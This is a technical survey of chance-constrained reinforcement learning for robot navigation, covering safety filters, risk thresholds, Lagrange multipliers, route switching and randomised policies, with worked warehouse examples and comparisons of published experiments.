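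For filters with a backup policy, Goodall and Belardinelli divide δ among the steps, as in risk allocation. Equal shares, which they consider typically too conservative, would again block the crossing. *RECREG* can also subtract only the immediate risk of each step from δ and adjust the remainder given that the robot survived. This leaves about 4.2% for the rest of the episode after the first step of the crossing, and 1.1% after the full crossing.

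The theorem also allows the backup policy to start with a risk of up to δ. This is too loose, because an unavoidable 4% risk on the first move could be added to later limits that total 5%. The designer should first subtract the unavoidable risk from δ.

They tested *RECREG* on small tasks that included navigation grids, where it usually met the required safety level. The exceptions were mostly in larger state spaces. The table compares a version that knows the transition probabilities with ProbShield, which divides the allowed risk among the possible next states:

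| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*: safety / return | ProbShield: safety / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.978 / 0.93 |
| Colour bomb, second version | 0.99 | 0.997 / 26.3 | 0.985 / 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.993 / 0.966 |

*RECREG* had a higher return than ProbShield in all three. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of actions, which makes training harder. They also compared *RECREG* with earlier methods, including Recovery RL, which uses a safety critic and a backup policy. The earlier methods were less consistently safe and often had lower returns even when they met the constraint.

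Very small per-step limits can prevent the learned policy from ever acting. In one task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a limit of 0.0001 made the filter intervene at every step. The system was perfectly safe, but the backup policy chose every action. In an obstacle task from the same paper, the filtered policy was also perfectly safe, with a return of 32.2. PPO with a multiplier was just as safe and had a return of 32.9, so this task does not show a benefit from filtering.

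### How errors in the critic move the limit

If the critic underestimates every risk by 0.04, a limit of 0.05 allows actions with a true risk of up to 0.09. In the four-move example, the robot could then drive into the picking zone, as it could with a limit of 0.10. If the critic overestimates every risk by 0.05, no move meets the limit and the robot backs away.

Random errors in the risk estimates can also weaken the limit, because the filter only has to underestimate the risk of one attractive action. Suppose that 50 candidate actions each have a true risk of 0.08, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each candidate has about a 7% chance of passing a limit of 0.05, but the chance that at least one passes is 97%. A policy could learn to exploit these errors by preferring actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

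Small errors also accumulate over long episodes. When γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the risk estimates can add almost 20 percentage points to the bound by Wagener and colleagues. This is a worst case, but it means that a strict guarantee requires a very accurate critic. *ProSh* (2025) tracks the remaining risk as part of the state. Its guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its backup critic, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

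Shithil and Liu measured the errors of a critic like the one by Srinivasan and colleagues on robot arm tasks. When a real robot inserted a USB plug, the critic detected 58% of unsafe trajectories under familiar conditions and 51% after changes to the cables and surrounding objects. Their own critic, which also estimates its uncertainty, detected 82% and 57%. They set its risk limits, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, using 50 successful and 50 failed trials per task. These limits separate likely failures from likely successes, so a limit near 0.5 does not mean that the robot may fail in half of its episodes.

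Conformal calibration is a more formal way to choose a limit from test data. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the designer collects the critic's scores for unsafe actions outside its training data. With 99 such actions and a target of 5%, the limit is the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same distribution then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the limit.

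This 5% is the chance of missing an unsafe action, not the probability of a violation, and it is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 actions per set, about 9% of sets would produce a limit that misses more than 8% of unsafe actions. The guarantee can also fail if the policy learns to propose different kinds of unsafe action. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching rule as prediction errors appear and reports fewer unsafe actions than with fixed limits.

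### Training with a filter

A safety filter can prevent collisions even when a robot's policy is badly undertrained. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions in four simulated traffic scenarios. It had no collisions when its actions passed through a filter based on a model of the vehicle.

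The policy itself was no safer, though. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. If the filter corrects every dangerous action, training does little to stop the policy from proposing them. In Wagener and colleagues' experiment with the running robot, a simple filter based on predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the filter.

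One remedy is to penalise the policy for interventions. Wagener and colleagues treat each intervention as the end of the episode, with a penalty of −1. This works only if the filter allows at least one action in every state, and they suspect that the height-based filter did not meet this condition. Pfrommer and colleagues penalise the difference between the proposed and corrected action distributions. They prove that the best policy under this penalty needs no corrections, if the network can represent that policy and training finds it.

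The designer can also keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The constraint then applies to the policy and filter together, so testing either one alone would measure the wrong violation probability.

In *DODGER* (2026), a method for robots navigating among moving obstacles, the robot carries out the policy's own actions during training, and the filter calculates a safer action only as a reference for learning. This prevents the policy from relying on corrections, but the robot also carries out the policy's mistakes, so such training should be done in a simulator.

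## Why a tighter threshold can switch the route

In the four-move example, lowering the safety filter's limit from 0.10 to 0.05 removed the robot's most likely move, so the robot would probably head for the perimeter instead. A stricter δ can also change a whole route. A warehouse has only a few sensible routes across it, each with its own collision probability, so a small reduction in δ can rule out the one the robot was using.

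### Three routes

Suppose that the robot has three routes to its goal:

| Route | Cost | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, through the middle of the picking zone | 20 | 0.20 |
| B, along the edge of the zone | 32 | 0.08 |
| C, around the perimeter | 36 | 0.01 |

If the robot must use the same route in every episode, the cheapest one that meets the constraint depends on δ as follows:

| Threshold | Best single route | Cost |
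|---|---|---|
| δ ≥ 0.20 | A | 20 |
| 0.08 ≤ δ < 0.20 | B | 32 |
| 0.01 ≤ δ < 0.08 | C | 36 |
| δ < 0.01 | none | – |

Tightening δ from 0.19 to 0.09 changes nothing, because B is the best route at both values. Tightening it from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the cost by 60% and cuts the collision probability from 20% to 8%. A designer who tries only two thresholds could therefore conclude that δ has no effect or a very large one, depending on which two they try.

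If the threshold is below 0.01, no route meets the constraint. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) starts with the safest policy to check whether the constraint can be met, as Geibel and Wysotzki do. It also calculates the lowest-cost policy, because if that policy is already safe enough, the constraint makes no difference.

Without this check, a designer may wait for training to solve an impossible problem. At δ = 0.005, even route C exceeds the allowed violation probability by 0.005, so the dual update never stops raising λ. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) handle this case in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* by resetting the threshold to the lowest risk their planner can find. Here the planner would return C, which collides twice as often as the designer allowed,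 so it should also report that it changed the threshold.

### The multiplier as a slope

On a graph with collision probability on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, route A is at the lower right, C is at the upper left, and B is between them. The cost-risk frontier shows the lowest cost available at each level of risk. For single routes, it is a staircase that steps down at 0.08 and 0.20.

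Training with a fixed λ minimises cost + λ × collision probability. On the graph, all points with the same total lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the total means sliding this line down as far as possible while it still touches one of the routes. A shallow line ends at A and a steep one at C:

| λ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
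| 84.2 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| 120 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |

A gives way to C at

$$
\lambda=\frac{36-20}{0.20-0.01}\approx 84 .
$$

At this slope, lowering the collision probability by one percentage point worsens the original objective by 0.84. B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 100, and a lower total than C only if λ is below 57. No λ meets both conditions, so no λ selects B, although B is the best single route for every δ from 0.08 up to 0.20.

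This happens because B lies above the straight line between A and C. At a collision probability of 0.08, the line is at a cost of 30.1 and B is at 32. If B's cost were 28, it would lie below the line and be the optimal route for any λ between 67 and 114.

A more careful search for λ doesn't help. For δ = 0.10, the method in the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues would start with λ between 0 and 178 and repeatedly halve the interval. Every trial would return A or C, and the interval would shrink toward 84.

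In one map from the 2026 simulations by Schmid and colleagues, a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a narrow slit or go around the obstacle. Raising λ from 14 to 16 increased the probability of reaching the target safely only from 46% to 47%. The probability then rose to 64% at λ = 18 and 96% at λ = 20, as the robot shifted to the detour.

Training may not find the best route even when λ can select it. On a map with a slit and a required success probability of 0.6, the policy from dynamic programming used the slit, while the policy from reinforcement learning took the long way. Successful deliveries had an average cost of 16.3 under the learned policy, compared with 14.3 under the dynamic programming policy. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the learned policy may have been too cautious because training started from a very safe policy and relaxed it gradually.

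A surrogate constraint can also change which route training selects. In an example from the 2023 paper, one policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps in 10% of episodes and stays unsafe. Another is unsafe only at the last step, in 20% of episodes. The average number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. If both perform equally well on the task, training on this average selects the second policy, which is unsafe in twice as many episodes, however large λ is.

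### When the change is gradual

The robot's behaviour changes smoothly if it can adjust something continuous, such as its distance from an obstacle. Suppose that it passes a wall at a planned distance d, and that its sideways position error at the closest point has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It hits the wall if the error towards the wall exceeds d, so

$$
\mathbb{P}(\text{collision})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\le\delta
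\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
d\ \ge\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),
$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 10 cm, the required distances are:

| δ | Smallest planned distance |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.4 cm |
| 0.10 | 12.8 cm |
| 0.05 | 16.4 cm |
| 0.01 | 23.3 cm |
| 0.001 | 30.9 cm |

Every reduction in δ now moves the path a little. If each extra centimetre adds a penalty of 0.1, the frontier is a smooth curve that gets steeper as the risk falls. Its slope corresponds to λ ≈ 5.7 at δ = 0.10, 37.5 at δ = 0.01 and 297 at δ = 0.001, and each of these values selects a single distance. Schmid and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the whole frontier curves in this way, a single deterministic policy is optimal at each threshold.

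A tighter threshold can also force the robot to slow down. Suppose that in every episode a person steps out somewhere in the 10 metres ahead of the robot, with all distances equally likely, and that the robot brakes immediately at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s it needs 1 metre to stop, so the collision probability is 10%. At 1 m/s it needs 0.25 metres, and the probability is 2.5%. Making the threshold four times as strict, from 10% to 2.5%, therefore halves the permitted speed and doubles the travel time.

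Gradual changes and jumps can occur on the same map. Suppose a doorway leaves the robot's centre 50 cm of free width, again with σ = 10 cm. Tightening δ from 5% to 2% moves the path closer to the middle. Even in the exact middle, the robot is only 25 cm from contact on each side, so its collision probability is about 1.2%. If δ falls below that, the robot has to take another route or improve its position control.

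### Mixing two routes

A robot that can choose its route at random before each episode has a cheaper option than B. At δ = 0.10, it can take A with probability q and C otherwise, where

$$
0.20\,q+0.01\,(1-q)=0.10
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
q=\frac{0.09}{0.19}\approx 0.474 .
$$

The mixture's average cost is 0.474 × 20 + 0.526 × 36 ≈ 28.4, compared with 32 for B. Part of this reduction comes from taking more risk, since the mixture collides in 10% of episodes and B in 8%. A mixture with the same collision probability as B has an average cost of 30.1, which is still lower than B's.

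| δ | Cost of the best single route | Share of episodes on A in the mixture | Cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 0.15 | 32 | 74% | 24.2 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 47% | 28.4 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 21% | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 0% | 36.0 |

Choosing randomly between routes A and C makes the cost change linearly with δ instead of in steps. Mixing routes can't satisfy a δ below 0.01, the risk of the safest route, because an average risk can't be lower than the smallest risk in it.

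The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues proves that a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough for a problem with one chance constraint. Each policy is a point on the graph, and mixtures fill in the area between the points. Any point on the lower edge of that area lies on a line between two of the policy points. Learning both policies is no harder than finding the critical λ, where their totals are equal. The method in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) mixes two such policies in the proportion that gives exactly the required safety.

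Random choice is useful in more complicated problems too. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that probabilistic constraints generally require randomised policies. Brázdil and colleagues, citing a 1999 book by Altman, call such policies strictly more powerful than deterministic ones. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures and uses a linear program to choose the action probabilities with the highest estimated payoff within the risk limit.

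After each move, the planner recalculates how much risk it may take in the rest of the episode. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 0.6 and an action fails half the time. If r is the risk after surviving that action, the total risk is 0.5 + 0.5r, so r can be at most 0.2. For the three routes, the same rule would set the remaining limit to 0.20 once the robot had drawn A, and to 0.01 once it had drawn C.

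Results from their smallest maze appear to show such a mixture. Every successful run had a payoff of exactly 40 with a limit of 0, and exactly 70 with a limit of 0.25. With a limit of 0.1, successful runs averaged 53.7 with a standard deviation of 14.95, almost exactly what would result if 46% of them had earned 70 and the rest 40.

Dual ascent can also produce a mixture by alternating between routes from one episode to the next. In the warehouse simulation by Arief and colleagues, this lowered the average cost to 25.49, compared with 29.35 for their best single policy. They found that single policy by searching over λ, which would miss a route like B, so a single policy with a lower average cost may exist. A designer who keeps only the last policy from dual ascent loses the mixture. In the three-route example, that policy would be either A, which violates δ = 0.10, or C, which has a cost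 of 36.

### Choosing between two actions

A policy can also randomise during the episode. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a policy that picks two candidate actions in each state and tosses a weighted coin between them. If w is the probability of the first action, the policy solves

$$
\max_{a_1,a_2,w}\ w\,Q(s,a_1)+(1-w)\,Q(s,a_2)
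\quad\text{subject to}\quad
w\,P(s,a_1)+(1-w)\,P(s,a_2)\ge 1-\delta .
$$

Here Q is the expected return after an action and P is the probability of staying safe for the next T steps, both under the optimal policy. Shen and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, an optimal policy needs to randomize between at most two actions in each state. The argument is the same as for routes, with each action as a point on the graph. When δ = 0, a deterministic policy is enough, because every action the policy might choose must be safe.

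In one simulation, a point had to reach a goal beyond two dangerous regions. With a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy always went around the side and had an average reward of 0.87. At the same violation probability, the flipping-based policy had an average reward of 1.83 because it sometimes crossed the gap between the regions and otherwise took a more cautious detour. This advantage disappeared when the violation probability was above about 22%, where the deterministic policy could also cross the gap.

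Finding the best coin-flip probability for every state is usually impractical, so the paper also describes a simpler method. The designer trains several policies at different thresholds with an existing algorithm, then uses a linear program to choose two of them and a fixed probability of using each.

The linear program averages the returns and risks of complete policies, which is correct if the robot draws one policy per episode. The published procedure instead draws a policy at every time step. A robot doing this with routes A and C could start towards the picking zone, turn back and set off again, and its cost and risk would not match the calculated averages.

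### The objection to mixing

At δ = 0.10, the mixture sends the robot along route A in 47% of episodes. In each of these, it faces a 20% chance of collision, twice the threshold, and the control software has this information before the robot moves. The other episodes are much safer, but that doesn't reduce the risk to a person in the picking zone during a route A episode.

One reply is that the chance constraint limits the probability of a collision before the route is drawn. Someone who does not know which route the robot will take faces a 10% chance that the episode ends in a collision. Using B also means accepting a known risk of 8% when a route with a 1% risk is available, but any policy that uses its risk allowance to save money makes a similar trade-off.

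Banning random choices would not fully remove the problem either, because a deterministic policy can base its choice of route on random events in the environment. Suppose the robot's first move slips in 10% of episodes, with no effect on the cost or risk of either route. A deterministic policy could take A after a slip and C otherwise. It would collide in 2.9% of episodes at an average cost of 34.4, so at δ = 0.05 it would meet the constraint at a lower average cost than C.

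Schmid and colleagues (2023) call deliberate failures, like the delivery robot's abandoned deliveries, controversial for many applications. In one of their simulations, a vehicle that has entered a forbidden area keeps driving through it because the episode already counts as a failure. This lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260 at the same 90% safety. They conclude that the standard formulation suits tasks that repeat many times from the same starting state and in which the constraint stops mattering once violated.

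The average is therefore a reasonable measure if the designer cares about the total number of collisions over thousands of similar runs. If each run must stay within the threshold, the requirement should also apply after the draw. That would exclude A at δ = 0.10 and make B the best choice. The state-by-state constraint used by Shen and colleagues partly does this, because a robot already committed to route A, with a 20% risk in the next T steps, would violate a threshold of 0.10.

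### Finding the best single policy

Deterministic policies are easier to predict and inspect than random ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under most common constraints, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. For chance constraints in general, no fast algorithm can find even an approximate solution unless P = NP.

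McMahan's algorithm efficiently finds near-optimal deterministic policies under one expected-cost constraint. It should work for the warehouse example, where a cost of 1 per contact makes the expected cost equal to the violation probability. It would not work for a limit on the probability that light bumps exceed a budget.

Another approach, described in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), is to train a stochastic policy and then deploy a deterministic version of it. If the policy has learned a mixture of routes, the deterministic version can exceed the collision threshold. At δ = 0.12, the best mixture takes A in 58% of episodes, so a robot that always took the more probable route would always take A and collide in 20% of episodes instead of 12%.

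*On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Yi, Lu and Wu, 2025) presents a method that searches directly for the best deterministic policy. It estimates the transition probabilities, simulates every deterministic policy, discards those that appear to violate the constraint, and returns the best of the rest. The warehouse has more than 10¹⁵⁰ deterministic policies, so the method is practical only for much smaller problems.

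The guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between δ and the closest violation probability of any policy. For the three routes, Δ is 0.06 at δ = 0.14 and 0.01 at δ = 0.09, so the stricter threshold needs 36 times as many samples if nothing else changes. At δ = 0.08, Δ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

The 2026 method by Lu and Yi avoids this problem by accepting only policies that satisfy the constraint with some margin. If each action has only a few possible next states, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of states rather than the square of that number. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

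The algorithm's safety margin can also change which route it chooses. The algorithm subtracts three quarters of a chosen margin ρ from the threshold δ. With δ = 0.09 and ρ = 0.02, the limit becomes 0.075, so the algorithm rejects B and returns C, at an extra cost of 4. Halving ρ raises the limit to 0.0825, which allows B again, but checking safety to this precision takes about four times as many samples. At δ = 0.15, B is within the limit with either margin.

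## What navigation experiments show when the threshold is varied

The three-route example predicts that as δ falls, a robot limited to one route will switch routes suddenly, while a robot that mixes routes will become safer gradually. In navigation experiments, more caution generally leads to longer, safer routes, but most of these experiments tested only one or two thresholds or varied something other than the threshold.

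### The warehouse sweep

Arief and colleagues ran the most complete of these experiments on their 20 by 20 warehouse map. Commands slipped with probability 0.10, and entering a cell of the picking zone led to contact with probability 0.16. They varied the threshold, which they call a risk budget, from 0.30 down to 0.02. They trained for 800 episodes on each of ten versions of the map, which had the same layout but different floor costs.

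The picking zone is two columns wide, so a robot that drives straight through enters two of its cells and makes contact with probability 1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.294. Without a threshold, the contact rate was slightly higher, at 0.307, probably because a slip sometimes keeps the robot in the zone for an extra move.

The robot plans with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that finds the cheapest path through a network by adding up a weight for each link. The chance of getting through the zone is a product, 0.84 × 0.84, so Arief and colleagues take logarithms to turn it into a sum:

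$$
w_\lambda(s,a)=w(s,a)+\lambda\big(-\log(1-\hat p(s,a))\big).
$$

Here w is the ordinary weight of the move, including the expected effect of slips, and p̂ is the contact rate observed so far. The second term, called a log-survival weight, adds up along a route to λ times the negative logarithm of the probability of completing the route without contact.

Each cell of the picking zone therefore adds about 0.174λ, and a straight crossing adds 0.349λ. If the detour's total would otherwise be 12 higher than the crossing's, the planner switches to the detour once λ exceeds 12/0.349 ≈ 34.

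A dual update changes λ after every episode, with a step size of 300/√k in episode k. With δ = 0.10, a contact in episode 100 raises λ by 27 and an episode without contact lowers it by 3. After one contact, the robot can therefore go around the perimeter for several episodes before λ falls far enough for the robot to cross again.

As the threshold δ fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the average cost rose by 52%, from 22.41 to 33.99. Arief and colleagues describe their thresholds as spanning two orders of magnitude, but the largest is only 15 times the smallest.

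At the strictest threshold, the robot took only about half the risk it was allowed. If its only choices were a crossing with a 30.7% contact rate and a detour with a 1.1% rate, it could have crossed in about 3% of episodes and still met the constraint.

The costs quoted earlier, 25.49 for alternating between routes and 29.35 for the best single policy, come from this sweep. The paper reports only this pair for δ = 0.20 and δ = 0.10 and doesn't specify which threshold it belongs to. It is probably 0.20, because linear interpolation between the two ends of the sweep gives a contact rate of 0.20 at a cost of 25.49, and a cost of about 30 at a contact rate of 0.10. The 13% saving doesn't compare the policies at equal risk, because the single policy was much safer than the threshold required.

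Arief and colleagues calculated each policy's contact rate exactly, so the rates have no sampling error from test episodes. But they are averages over time, and at intermediate thresholds the rate on individual versions of the map could exceed the limit.

The result also depends on the fixed penalty for contact, which was 25 in this sweep. In the same paper's main experiment, the penalty was 80 and the contact probability per cell was 0.14. The lower contact probability should have made crossing the zone more attractive, but the optimal policy still avoided it and made contact in only 1.6% of episodes. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.02 with those settings would not have changed the route, because the best unconstrained policy already met every threshold.

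### Three earlier maps

Geibel and Wysotzki used a 6 by 6 grid with 11 error cells along two edges. The grid had two goals, one next to the error cells and one in the opposite corner. A move went in one of the three unintended directions with probability 0.21. They set the threshold to 0.13 for every starting cell and did not vary it.

The experiment varied the weight on the return, ξ, rather than the threshold, and kept the weight on risk at 1. A return weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty weight of λ = 1/ξ. Training began with ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy, and raised ξ in steps as long as every starting cell met the threshold. It stopped at ξ = 0.64, or λ ≈ 1.6.

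The safest policy kept the risk below 0.13 in all 25 non-error cells. From one cell near the middle, it headed for a goal six moves away even though the other goal was two moves away. The policy with the highest return exceeded the threshold in two cells. Its average return was 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the safest policy, so caution reduced the average return by at most about 4% on this map. The final policy was between these two and met the threshold everywhere.

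In Tessler and colleagues' Mars rover experiment, the rover starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach the top right. Shorter paths pass more rocks, and hitting a rock ends the episode. The rover moves as commanded with probability 0.95 and randomly otherwise. The researchers trained it with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, and their illustration of the learned policies shows a safer path at the stricter threshold.

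These two thresholds differ by a factor of 50, so the experiment does not show at which threshold between them the path changed, or whether it changed all at once. During training, Tessler and colleagues tested the policy on 1,024 episodes at a time. A rover with a true crash rate of 1% would usually crash in 4 to 17 of them. The tests could easily distinguish the two thresholds but could not show precisely whether a policy met the stricter one.

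Srinivasan and colleagues built a map with a narrow bridge running straight from the start to the goal between two lava pits. The agent can also take a longer route around both pits. With action noise of 0.2, the agent learned to take the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and to cross the bridge when it was 0.2. They report that both behaviours were consistent across multiple trials, but they do not say how many.

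This is the clearest change of route in the earlier work, but the safety filter applies the limits of 0.05 and 0.2 to a critic's estimate for each action. That estimate discounts later failures, so the limits are not thresholds on the probability of a violation during an episode. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.65 for this map. If the experiment used that value, a fall certain to happen in seven steps would count as 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049 and would pass the stricter limit.

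The bridge experiment shows that the limit can change the route, but not that a limit of 0.05 keeps falls below 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues did not report how often the agent fell at each of the two limits, and the 1% fall rate mentioned earlier comes from a different experiment. Their default limit was 0.1.

### Changing the penalty or the attitude to risk

In their 2022 paper on the gradient of the safety probability, Chen and colleagues gave an agent 20 steps to cross a square map, 10 units wide, with five circular obstacles. The straight line from the start at (1, 8.5) to the goal at (9, 1.5) runs through two of the obstacles. The researchers varied the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 14 and did not set a threshold. Over 1,000 test episodes per policy, larger weights made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

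All of the randomness on this map came from the normally distributed noise that the policy added to its chosen velocity. Without this noise, the agent would have a different collision rate and might be able to pass closer to the obstacles.

The collision check was also coarse, because the constraint checks only the agent's position at the end of each step. The straight-line distance to the goal is 10.6 units, so an agent that reaches it in 20 steps must cover at least 0.53 units per step on average. Its path could cut across the edge of an obstacle between two checks and still count as safe.

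A follow-up, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), set only one threshold, δ = 0.05, on a similar map with five obstacles. Across five training runs, average safety over time approached the required 0.95. The multiplier λ settled at about 20 with one gradient estimator and about 10 with another, although both reached the same safety level and a similar return. Its final value therefore depended on the training method as well as the map.

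Useful penalty weights differed between maps, as they did between the simulated robots described earlier. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* swept weights from 10 to 50 on the five-obstacle map, and from 50 to 1,500 on a map with one large obstacle, where episodes were longer and the policy was less flexible.

Other experiments have varied how strongly the planner avoids bad outcomes. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018) compares two policies on a 50 by 50 grid with 300 obstacle cells, each tested in 500 runs:

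| Policy | Crashes | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 41 (8.2%) | 38.1 |
| Risk-averse | 6 (1.2%) | 57.6 |

The risk-averse policy took longer routes, and its cost was 51% higher, similar to the increase in the warehouse. But its designers could not have specified a crash rate of 1.2% in advance, because the setting they changed was not a probability.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports the same trade-off on a grid where the agent can get stuck in difficult terrain. Raising the risk-aversion parameter from 0.001 to 1,000 increased the average cost from 0.167 to 0.30. But the worst cost at the higher setting was only 0.48, while agents following less cautious policies sometimes got stuck for long periods.

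### How well the experiments support a change of route

The table compares the experiments by what they varied and how they checked the result:

| Experiment | What varied | Achieved risk compared with the threshold | Training runs behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki, 6 by 6 grid | Penalty weight, with δ = 0.13 | Yes, for every starting cell | Number not given |
| Tessler and colleagues, Mars rover | δ = 0.01 and 0.5 | Yes, in plots of training | Number not given |
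| Srinivasan and colleagues, lava pits | Limit on each action, 0.05 and 0.2 | No | "Multiple trials" |
| Chen and colleagues, five obstacles | Penalty weight, 0.5 to 14 | No threshold to compare with | Number not given |
| *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, five obstacles | Nothing in the constrained runs, with δ = 0.05 | Yes, as an average over time | Five |
| Arief and colleagues, warehouse | δ from 0.30 to 0.02 | Yes, calculated exactly and averaged | Ten versions of the map |

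The warehouse study is the only one in the table that tested more than two values of δ and measured the resulting violation rates. Its planner was given the map and the slip probability, so it had much less to learn than a neural network trained from scratch. The study is good evidence that a threshold can control the choice between two known routes, but weaker evidence that deep reinforcement learning will find the right route at each threshold.

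Running more test episodes does not make up for having few training runs. Chen and colleagues' 1,000 test episodes accurately measure the safety of one trained policy, but they do not show whether another training run would find the same path. Even if five out of five runs take the detour, the true proportion that would do so could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, it could still be as low as 74%.

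### Running a threshold sweep

A designer can avoid most of these gaps with a procedure like this:

1. Train one policy with no safety constraint and another that only minimises the violation probability. Their violation rates mark the range in which the threshold matters. In the warehouse sweep, any δ above 0.307 would have had no effect.
2. Choose thresholds within that range, spaced by a constant ratio, such as 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and so on. Keep the map, the noise, the crash penalty and the amount of training the same.
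3. At each threshold, train several policies with different random seeds.
4. Stop training, fix each final policy, and run it on fresh episodes from the intended starting position. Record whether each episode failed, what it cost and which route the robot took.
5. Plot the violation rate, the cost and the share of episodes on each route against δ, with a separate point for every training run.

The starting position in step 4 matters because training may use different ones. Tessler and colleagues sometimes started the rover in random cells, especially early in training, to help it explore. The crash rate in those episodes would not have been a fair measure of how often the rover crashes when it starts in the top left corner.

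The designer should decide how to classify routes before looking at the results. In the warehouse, a simple rule is to classify them by whether the robot enters the picking zone. Episodes that never reach the goal need their own category, because a robot that stands still never violates the safety constraint.

Costs also need careful treatment, because an episode that ends in a crash halfway to the goal is short and can make a risky route look low-cost if the crash carries no penalty. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* avoids this by averaging the cost over successful runs. Plotting that average next to the average over all episodes is useful.

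Plotting each run as a separate point shows whether each policy mixes routes or different policies take different routes. Suppose that ten runs with δ = 0.11 have an average violation rate of 10.5%. Every policy might take route A from the earlier example half of the time and route C otherwise, so that all ten meet the constraint. Or five policies might always take A and the other five always take C. The average would be the same, but the five that take A would break the constraint by failing in 20% of their episodes.

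### Telling a new route from a training failure

The following invented results use the three routes from the previous section. A costs 20 and has a 20% collision rate, B costs 32 with a rate of 8%, and C costs 36 with a rate of 1%. Each trained policy uses a single route, and the designer has run enough episodes to measure the rates accurately:

| δ | Violation rate | Average cost | Route taken |
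|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 20 | A |
| 0.15 | 1% | 36 | C |
| 0.10 | 8% | 32 | B |
| 0.05 | 1% | 36 | C |
| 0.02 | 4% | 41 | C |
| 0.005 | 0% | 60 | Never reaches the goal |

The policy trained at δ = 0.15 was not the best one available, since B was allowed at that threshold and had a lower cost. Any policy that meets a strict threshold also meets a looser one, so the lowest possible cost can never fall as the threshold gets stricter. Yet the cost of the trained policies falls from 36 to 32 between δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.10. Someone who looked only at the routes might wrongly conclude that the robot becomes cautious at 0.15, takes a risk again at 0.10, and then returns to caution.

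Tightening the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 requires the change from route B to route C, because B's violation rate is 8%. At 0.02, the robot takes the right route but follows it badly. The policy trained at 0.05 takes the same route with a lower cost and a violation rate of 1%, so it should replace the policy trained at 0.02. At 0.005, no route to the goal is safe enough, so the robot meets the constraint by not going to the goal, and more training would not help.

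This check requires no extra training. The designer tests all the policies from the sweep in the same way, then, for each threshold, selects the one with the best objective value among those that meet it, regardless of the threshold it was trained with. If the selected policy is clearly better than the one trained for that threshold, training failed there.

The check cannot reveal a route that none of the runs found. To test for one, the designer can program the route by hand and measure it, or start training from a policy that already follows it. On a small map, an exact planner can compute the best policy for comparison.

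Comparison with the optimal policy revealed a planning error in the main warehouse experiment of Arief and colleagues. A simplified planner ignored where a slip might take the robot. Its final policy made contact in 27.3% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for the optimal policy. Its cost was also 5.8 higher. Without the comparison, its route could have looked like a deliberate choice to accept more risk for a lower cost.

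Giving each obstacle its own multiplier can help explain why a route changed. Paternain and colleagues trained a navigating agent this way. A larger multiplier means that the obstacle restricts the agent more, and they expect that removing the constraint with the largest multiplier would improve the reward most. If one obstacle's multiplier rises sharply just before the agent changes route, that obstacle is probably the reason. Multipliers are comparable only within the same training setup, since they can differ between methods even on the same map.

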